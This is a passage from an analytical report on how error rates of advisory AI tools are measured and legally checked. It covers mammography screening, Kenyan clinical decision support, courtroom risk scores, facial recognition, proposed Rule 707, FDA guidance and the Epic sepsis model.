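MASAI measured the results of the whole system, which matter most to a screening programme. It can't show whether the gain came from the marks on the images or from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers. Hospitals that now want to copy the trial may also be buying a different version of the software. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to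 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, version 2.1 would send more of these cancers to a second reader. That is encouraging, but nobody has measured how radiologists perform with it in a trial like MASAI.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, which the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health uses in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County, has the best field evidence of any generative tool. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. A language model checks their notes as they type and warns of possible mistakes. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child with a condition she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

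*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study with OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed.

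Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. These raw rates are not adjusted for differences between clinics, and most clinics had more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and possibly no reduction. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a small one possible.

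The records improved much more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But patients with a fever got antibiotics about as often in both groups, and there was no clear difference in how officers treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. A tool that helps people write better notes will do well in a review of notes, even if it doesn't change how they treat patients. It's also possible that care improved but too few treatments failed in either group for the trial to detect it. The researchers mention an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

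The expert panel also rated 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, which appear in red. It judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Since it had rated only 82 warnings neutral or worse, at least 634 of those cases involved good advice. The main problem was probably that officers failed to act fully on good warnings.

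This is useful evidence about the tool's false alarms but not its misses, because the panel had no red warning to review when the tool failed to flag a dangerous prescription. The trial also took place in a private network that already audited its clinicians' work. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or catch fewer of its mistakes.

### When people ignore the tool

People in these studies often kept to their own judgment. If judges or clinicians mostly disregard a tool, its mistakes would seem to do little damage.

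An earlier review of AI Consult is evidence that clinicians can ignore most of a tool's output and still let much of its harmful advice into their notes. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors examine 1,469 records from 2024, before the trial. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have had the same bad idea before they saw the advice, so the tool did not necessarily cause all 67. It also helped to remove risks from clinicians' first notes in 118 visits.

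The fact that people ignore a tool also doesn't show whether it is accurate, and they may not keep ignoring it. A new judge may trust a risk score more, a growing caseload may leave less time to question it, or a legislature may make the tool's recommendation the default, as Kentucky's did.

In the Wisconsin trial, judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have required it in about 36%. The trial found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

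## When courts ask for an error rate

The judges in Dane County could use a risk score without anyone having to show how often it was wrong. If a prosecutor had called an expert witness to present the same score to a jury, the judge would first have had to decide whether the method behind it was reliable. Under American law, judges may demand an error rate for evidence that a party offers at trial to prove something, but they rarely demand one for information that helps a judge or police officer exercise discretion.

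### Expert evidence and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in federal courts. The party calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

The error-rate criterion comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), not from the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. In that case, which concerned whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told trial judges to check the reliability of scientific testimony themselves. It suggested that they consider a technique's known or potential error rate, along with whether it had been tested, whether it had been peer reviewed, whether there were standards for carrying it out, and whether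 scientists in the field accepted it.

A judge may weigh these factors as the case requires, so a missing error rate does not automatically keep evidence out. Courts have also accepted poorly supported error rates. In *United States v. Havvard* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld fingerprint evidence after an expert testified that the error rate for fingerprint comparison was essentially zero. He conceded that individual examiners make mistakes, but said that a second examiner's review reduced the risk. No large study supported his claim. Ulery and colleagues later tested 169 examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They found wrong matches in only 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, but missed matches in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person.

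The rules of evidence apply mainly at trial. Under Rule 1101, most of them do not apply when a federal judge issues a warrant, sets bail, sentences someone or revokes probation, and many states have similar exceptions. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so most defendants are sentenced without a trial where Rule 702 could have applied.

The exceptions exist for good reasons. Judges guard jurors against bad science partly because jurors have no experience with it, whereas a judge sees hundreds of risk scores. Bail hearings can be over in minutes, so courts couldn't hold a separate hearing on a score's reliability for each defendant. But a tool's error rate isn't specific to a defendant, so a county could measure it once and give the result to every judge.

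The exceptions also change which side an unknown error rate hurts. At trial, it hurts the party offering the evidence, which has to show that the method is reliable. At sentencing, the constitutional right to due process protects defendants from punishment based on inaccurate information, but the defendant generally has to show that the information was wrong and that the judge relied on it, which is very hard when the information is a score nobody has tested.

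### Malenchik v. State

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Before his sentencing, probation staff scored him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, or LSI-R, which estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. A second questionnaire, the SASSI, indicated that he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

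Malenchik appealed, arguing among other things that the scores had not been recognised as reliable enough for Indiana's Rule 702. In 2010 the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeal. Writing for the court in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Dickson (2010) first explained that Indiana's rules of evidence, except those on privileges, do not apply at sentencing. The court acknowledged that a defendant still has a right not to be sentenced on unreliable information, but it concluded from published research that both tools were reliable enough to consider.

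The court also ruled that judges may use the scores to decide whether to suspend a sentence, how to design probation and what treatment to order, but may not count a score as a reason for a harsher or more lenient sentence or use it to set the overall length. The LSI-R's manual supports this limit, stating that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

So the court did not let the judge's final say completely replace evidence about the tool, but it accepted rather thin evidence. It gave no error rate for the LSI-R. The favourable validation studies it cited came from states such as Iowa and Ohio. It named none from Indiana, although several probation departments there were using the tool. It listed a 2003 study of the tool's reliability in Pennsylvania as contrary authority but did not discuss it.

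For the SASSI, the court did give an accuracy, above 90% in all but one category. This figure came from the publisher's manual, which reported tests in treatment settings such as addiction and psychiatric clinics. Overall accuracy depends on how common the condition is among the people tested (see the first section). Dependence is presumably more common in an addiction clinic than in a probation office, so the figure may not hold for defendants like Malenchik.

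It is also hard to tell whether the scores only supplemented the judge's other reasons. Dickson pointed to those reasons, including that Malenchik had a long record and was on probation when he committed the offence. But the judge also said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI". A footnote in the opinion notes that the court reporter's punctuation leaves the meaning unclear. The words "according to the LSIR and the SASSI" may belong to the statement about risk, or they may begin a new sentence about the treatment the scores called for. An appeal court working from a transcript can't easily measure how much a score influenced sentencing.

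The court thought defendants could protect themselves by presenting contrary evidence or disputing how the test was done. That works for some mistakes. For example, the LSI-R asks probation staff to judge whether a person has "some room for improvement" or a "need for improvement", and a defence lawyer can argue that they judged wrongly. This is harder without the scoring sheets, which Malenchik complained his lawyer did not get before the hearing. But to argue that people who score 41 often don't reoffend, a defendant would need to know how many earlier defendants with that score did, and no individual defendant is likely to have that count.

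### State v. Loomis and the written warning

The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar challenge in *State v. Loomis* (2016), to Northpointe's COMPAS score, which the state had not finished testing. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge cited the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

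Loomis argued that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret. The court upheld his sentence, saying he could check the answers that went into the score, but it accepted that Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study of COMPAS on its own population. Judges could therefore consider a score but could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also could not treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely under supervision, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence.

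The court also required a written advisement in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. It must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it calculates the scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular individuals
- no study has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population
- some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should
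- the corrections department uses the tool for decisions made after sentencing, which is what it was developed for

The court had probation staff tell judges that the state had not finished its validation study, rather than ordering the state to finish it first. The warning is better than silence, and cheaper and faster than a study, but a judge who takes it seriously still doesn't know how much to discount the score.

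*Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, had already reported error rates for COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not charged with a new crime in the two years after being scored, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, partly because people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The Wisconsin court knew about the study and the dispute, but a judge reading the advisement learns only that studies have raised questions, without the figures.

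A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2017) argued that the advisement was unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because it doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are, most judges aren't equipped to evaluate a risk tool, and they are under pressure to use it. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin justices, wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. If the state's highest court could not find out, a trial judge with a standard warning is unlikely to do better.

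The best reply is that judges already discount risk scores without any warning, as they did in Kentucky and Virginia. Describing a tool as still being tested may also make people rely on it less. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, it had this effect on cadets but not on the public. However, knowing whether people should rely on a tool less requires a measured error rate.

A wrong score can also change a sentence even though courts may not treat scores as determinative. Suppose a defendant's record would support either probation or a year in jail, and an undecided judge chooses jail because the score is high. The judge can honestly list other reasons that independently justify the year, so the sentence satisfies *Loomis*, even though a lower score would have led to probation. Advice has the most effect in close cases like this.

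### Facial recognition as an investigative lead

Police usually describe a facial-recognition match as a lead. They then gather other evidence, and prosecutors may never mention the software at trial. In that case, Rule 702 doesn't apply to the match, and nobody has to show how often the software is wrong.

Such a lead can become the basis of a case, as it did when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. Kashmir Hill described the arrest in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the *New York Times*. A thief had stolen watches from a shop, and the Michigan State Police ran a blurry image from the security video through their software, which returned Williams's driving licence photo. Their report to Detroit police stated in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification, and added that it was "an investigative lead only" and did not justify an arrest.

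Detectives then showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The warning was clearer than the *Loomis* advisement, and a person checked the match, but the check was far from independent. The software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, and the contractor was comparing photos with her memory of the same video. Her choice therefore added little information about whether he was the thief. Reviewers find plausible mistakes like this one the hardest to catch.

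A vendor's error rate could also mislead police if they did not know what it counted. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If police search a database of 10 million photos, they should expect about 100 wrong matches from a single search, whether or not the thief is in the database. An officer who reads "99.999% accurate" might conclude that a match is almost certainly right. The useful figure is the positive predictive value, the share of matches that are correct, for searches like this one. It also depends on image quality and how likely the thief is to be in the database.

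Under Detroit's 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, police cannot arrest someone based solely on a facial-recognition match or a photo line-up that follows directly from one. This deals with the weak check better than a warning does, because it requires evidence from another source. The settlement doesn't require anyone to measure how often matches are wrong.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about facial recognition software, including its error rates. Police had used the software to identify a robbery suspect, and two witnesses then picked him out of photo line-ups. The prosecution's evidence was the witnesses' identification, but the court reasoned that the defence could use the software's weaknesses to question the whole investigation.

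### Florida v. Harris

The US Supreme Court has come closest to ruling on an advisory tool with no error rate from the field in a case about a drug-sniffing dog. In 2006, a Florida officer named William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Harris was nervous, had an open can of beer and refused a search. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door, so Wheetley searched the truck. He found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect. At another stop weeks later, Aldo signalled at the same truck again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Wheetley had kept records only of the alerts that led to arrests.

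The Florida Supreme Court ruled that to justify a search based on a drug dog's alert, police had to produce proof of the dog's training and certification as well as its field records, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges should consider all the circumstances, and that a dog's success in a proper certification or training programme can be enough to trust its alert if the defendant has a chance to challenge it.

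The Court didn't reject measurement in *Harris*, though someone defending unmeasured software might cite the case. Kagan argued that field records measure a dog's reliability badly. If the dog misses drugs, officers usually don't search the car, so nobody records the mistake. If it alerts and they find nothing, the drugs may have been well hidden, or the dog may have smelled what was there earlier. She thought controlled tests, where the trainers know which places contain drugs, were a better guide. The unrecorded misses are another case of the selective-labels problem, which researchers solve in the same way when they test software on cases with known answers.

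Kagan's preference for controlled tests has a drawback. Police need probable cause for a search, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. That is close to the alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, which a controlled test alone can't establish. Suppose a dog detects drugs 90% of the time and alerts falsely at 5% of clean cars. If 20% of the cars it sniffs contain drugs, 82% of its alerts will be right. If 2% do, only 27% will be right. Kagan's insistence on considering all the circumstances helps, since a driver's nervousness or an open can of beer may raise the probability. But an officer who takes a dog past every car in a queue has little evidence besides the alert. Field records are flawed, but they come closer to showing how often such searches find anything.

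The dog's handler may also influence it. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer had 18 teams search a building that contained no drugs or explosives, after telling the handlers that it might contain both. The handlers reported 225 false alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches produced none. The researchers couldn't tell whether the dogs had responded to cues from their handlers or the handlers had reported alerts that never happened. In either case, a certification test in which the handler knows where the drugs are would miss the problem. Under *Harris*, a defendant can argue that the test was too lax or that the handler cued the dog.

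Applied to software, *Harris* would support a court that trusted a tool after it did well in a controlled test, without asking for its field record, but not a court that trusted an untested tool. Wisconsin had no local test of COMPAS, and many advisory tools have no equivalent of a drug-detection dog's certification.

### Proposed Rule 707

The rules also have a gap at trial. If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies and the judge can examine whether the expert was right to rely on it. It is less clear what applies if a party offers the AI's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial-recognition result to the jury but merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal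 rules of evidence.

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. That version covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A judge could have admitted such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The rule would not have applied to the output of simple scientific instruments.

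By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics found "machine-generated" too broad, since it might include emails, faxes or a copy of the data on a phone.

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee settled on a redraft that applies to "artificial intelligence" instead. It drops the exception for simple instruments, writes the four Rule 702 requirements into the text and requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof.

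The committee's draft note to judges lists convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate "a low rate of error" as possible forms of the other proof. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. The party offering the output can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

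The note tells judges to consider several other things:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opposing side has had access to the system and enough information about it

Under these standards, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study would have been a strong reason to exclude a COMPAS score. The LSI-R score in Malenchik's case would have faced the same objection because there was no Indiana study.

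The note does not define a low rate of error or specify which errors count. If judges accepted overall error, a tool that rarely flagged anyone could easily pass when true cases are rare. A judge would need to ask for sensitivity, specificity and the share of true cases among people like those in the lawsuit. Opposing lawyers could raise this under the requirement to consider similar circumstances, if they know to do so.

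### Arguments for and against the rule

The committee's members and critics disagreed most about whether AI evidence should ever reach a jury without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, not discourage it. Other commenters worried that the rule would let courts admit AI conclusions without an expert, and some wanted to require an expert in every case.

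An expert is useful because lawyers can cross-examine a person but not software or a study. But an expert who has never seen the tool tested can only describe how it is supposed to work. Furman reports the opposing view that unbiased validation tests can prove a tool reliable, and that requiring an expert may become outdated as technology improves. The redraft is a compromise that leans towards experts. It would be stronger if it made clear that an expert's explanation does not replace a validation study.

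Some commenters also thought the rule premature. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem of people offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court. It said judges already had the power to require an expert, and that the rule might cover common technologies that include some AI. It preferred having no Rule 707. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied in their comments that such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

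Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agreed with them and gave the committee an example. Police often use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of a phone. She said a plain copy may not need an expert, but that changes if someone feeds the copied data into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships between people. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge could currently admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability.

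The prosecution and the defence both have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors probably offer such evidence more often than defendants do. Neither side presented a count of how often this happens. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research body, surveyed federal judges about deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI, and 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a challenge to one. The committee's report has no comparable figure for AI conclusions offered without an expert, so the dispute over whether the rule is premature rests on examples.

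### What the rule would leave out

Even if the judiciary adopts the redraft, it will apply only to AI output that a party offers at trial without an expert. The table shows how this would affect the kinds of advice discussed in this section.

| Use of the output | Current check on reliability | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert relies on it at trial | Rule 702 | No, because Rule 702 already applies |
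| A witness without expertise presents it at trial | Unclear | Yes |
| Police use a match to find a suspect, and only witnesses identify him at trial | None at trial for the match | No |
| An officer uses an alert to justify a search | Probable cause | No |
| A judge reads a risk score at sentencing | Due process | No |

Whether the rule covers a facial-recognition match could therefore depend on whether the prosecutor shows it to the jury. This gives prosecutors a reason to keep a weak match out of the courtroom and rely on the witness it led them to. Many cases already work this way, and the rule would do nothing to discourage it.

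The committee writes rules for evidence, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not regulating sentencing. Another body would have to require validation of sentencing tools, such as a legislature, a state supreme court or the agency that buys the tool.

### The October panels and the current position

The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft for another round of comments. Instead, it invited technical experts and practising lawyers to its autumn meeting to discuss Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Changes to the federal rules normally take effect on 1 December, so the earliest date was December 2029.

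The panels met in Boston on 15 October. According to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the speakers struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, which would make it hard to know when the rule applied. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spreadsheet that forecasts a company's lost profits would arguably meet that definition. The article also describes the committee as apparently split.

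A definition based on what the output is used for might avoid some of the trouble. The draft already covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A judge applying that test could ask whether the output is a conclusion that requires expertise, and might not need to decide whether the machine counts as AI. But the committee started with a similar definition in 2025, and commenters objected that the rule was too broad.

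By 3 November, Overley (2026) had reported in Law360 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project because of concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Ontario has gone further. A committee there has sent the attorney general a proposal for rules on AI evidence, including disclosure requirements. In US federal courts, Rule 707 remains a draft. Unless a judge demands more, a party can still try to present an AI tool's conclusion to a jury through a witness who doesn't know how often the tool is wrong.

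## Medical software that clinicians are expected to check

Under US law, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device, partly because clinicians can check its advice. Developers can sell exempt software without showing the FDA any test results.

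To be exempt, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
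- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, because the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

None of the conditions mentions how often the software's advice is wrong.

### Which software stays under regulation

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image or a pattern, meaning repeated or sequential measurements, is a device, whoever reviews the result. For example, readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, so software can use it and stay exempt.

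Breast-screening software like that in the Swedish trial is therefore a device in the United States, even when a radiologist reads every image. Images may be treated differently because a clinician can read a laboratory value and judge what it means, but cannot see how software turned millions of pixels into a score. However, a statistical model that combines hundreds of ordinary entries from a patient's record can be just as hard to follow, and its inputs alone would not make it a device.

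Software must also leave the choice to the clinician, for example by ranking treatments for an irregular heartbeat rather than giving a specific instruction to treat. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers is still a device.

The FDA also thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is critical and urgent. Much of the guidance consists of paired examples, and several pairs describe similar software but differ in how much time the clinician has.

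| The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | The FDA does |
|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Estimates the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements, to guide urgent care |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

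This is the same reasoning as in the earlier case of an alarm that leaves no time for review. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. The objection about evidence is fair, and in the pathology experiment, participants under a countdown were no more likely to abandon right answers because of wrong advice. But the FDA only needs to show that hurried people lack the time to check software, not that they trust it more.

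The law firm Covington points out that the FDA did not define a time-critical decision in 2022 and still hasn't. The FDA's examples clarify only some cases. For instance, it treats software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but doesn't specify how soon the hospitalisation would have to be.

### What a clinician needs to know

For software to meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and validated it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge how well it is likely to work on their own patients. The software should also flag data missing for the individual patient, such as a test result.

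In one FDA example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest what to do after a woman's annual mammogram. The software works from the radiologist's report, the decision is not urgent, and the label summarizes the software's performance. The FDA still considers it a device because the label omits which inputs the software uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data from a comparable mix of patients, and which factors drove each recommendation. Without this information, the clinician can't tell whether the results would hold elsewhere.

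The information a clinician needs to check the software's advice depends on how the software works. If it applies a published guideline, the clinician can read the guideline and see whether it fits the patient. If a model learned its recommendations from past records, there may be no rule to read. The clinician can look at the factors that influenced the score, but such explanations did little to help people notice bad advice in the experiments described earlier. The best evidence available is how the model performed on previous patients, so reviewing the basis of its advice largely means looking at its measured error rate.

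The FDA therefore treats validation results as part of what makes human review possible, but it does not require developers to provide them. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means recommended but not required. Developers can use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the advice. They also decide initially whether their software is exempt, so the FDA may never see the label.

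The FDA has also set no minimum accuracy for the software's recommendations. It expects the software's medical sources, such as clinical studies and guidelines, to be reliable, but reliable sources don't guarantee good advice. If a developer truthfully reports that its software picked the best of four treatments in 40% of test cases, nothing in the four conditions disqualifies the software for being wrong in the other 60%, and a busy clinician may never see that figure.

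The law's one safeguard against exempt software that turns out to be dangerous is that the health secretary can bring it back under device regulation. The secretary must first find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, then give notice and allow comments. Evidence of likely harm is hard to gather because developers of exempt software, unlike device makers, don't have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused.

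### Changes since 2022

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington and Cooley both consider the change modest. The table draws on their comparisons.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation | A device, because exempt software had to offer a list of options | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
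| Risk scores | Generally a device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some, such as long-term heart risk |
| Urgent decisions | A device, because such software did not count as making recommendations | Still a device, because the clinician has no time to review the advice |
| Information about the patient | Had to be of a kind that clinicians commonly discuss | Can also be other information whose relevance accepted sources support |
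| Explaining the basis of the advice | Detailed recommendations | Similar recommendations, with more emphasis on avoiding information overload |

The change for single recommendations removes an absurd requirement in the 2022 guidance, under which a developer whose software identified the one suitable antibiotic apparently had to add unsuitable ones. The change also gives clinicians less reason to think, since they have to choose among three options but can simply agree with one. The guidance includes no evidence on whether lists make clinicians check more carefully.

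Covington also notes that the FDA did not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. The software could wrongly rule out the better drug and show the clinician a single answer, and the developer might believe that no other option was appropriate. To find out how often this happens, the developer would have to compare the software's single answers with independent judgments of the same cases.

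These tools are still legally devices. The FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against them, and it could change that policy without an act of Congress. The agency also left open how the conditions apply to generative AI, such as chatbots that answer doctors' questions. Covington says neither version of the guidance addresses AI, which is nearly right, since the 2026 version mentions AI techniques only in a list of ways to produce a recommendation.

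### The Epic sepsis model

The FDA treats software as a medical device if it detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. Yet hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before April 2024, when the agency first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by a different company, Prenosis. Software in a regulated category can therefore reach patients without a public check of its error rate.

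The first version was a statistical formula that combined information such as age, laboratory results and medication. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Little independent evidence of its performance was public.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The figures in the table are calculated from the counts they reported.

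| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases. It issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. An alert could have helped most in the sepsis cases where clinicians were slow to give antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 of these, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

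The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from the timing of the scores. When the Michigan researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. These late scores make the model look more accurate but give no early warning. Another Michigan team, Kamran and co-authors, reported in 2024 that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before clinicians had started to test or treat for sepsis. The model's inputs included signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so it could appear to confirm a doctor's judgment when it was partly repeating it.

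Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to miss few cases, and had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The tuning objection is stronger, but it also means that a hospital could not judge from Epic's own figures how well the model would work there.

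In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data. Independent results for this version are much better. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of 35,076 emergency department visits that found an AUC of 0.90, in addition to their own study and the four-system study.

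Positive predictive value rose only from 12% in the Michigan test of the first version to 14.5% in the Boston test of the second, but this understates the improvement because sepsis was twice as common in the Michigan data. With the sensitivity and specificity measured in Michigan, the first version would have had a positive predictive value of about 6% in Boston. An alert from the first version roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis, and an alert from the second multiplied them by about five. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different hospitals and did not count sepsis in exactly the same way.

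Even the better version creates a lot of work. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate it locally, plan how staff will handle false alerts and find ways to silence repeated ones. Results for other sepsis alerts vary even more. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two Houston emergency departments, cites earlier work in which emergency department alerts had sensitivities from 10% to 100%.

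Clinicians were free to ignore the alerts throughout, and their review did not reveal the problem. A nurse who checks several false alerts in a shift can tell that many are wrong. But no alert appears for a patient the model misses, so ward staff could not easily learn that it was missing two-thirds of the patients it should have flagged. The researchers found this by counting cases in the hospital's records.

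### The rule on information about predictive tools

Until recently, another federal rule partly made up for the FDA's reliance on voluntary labelling. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

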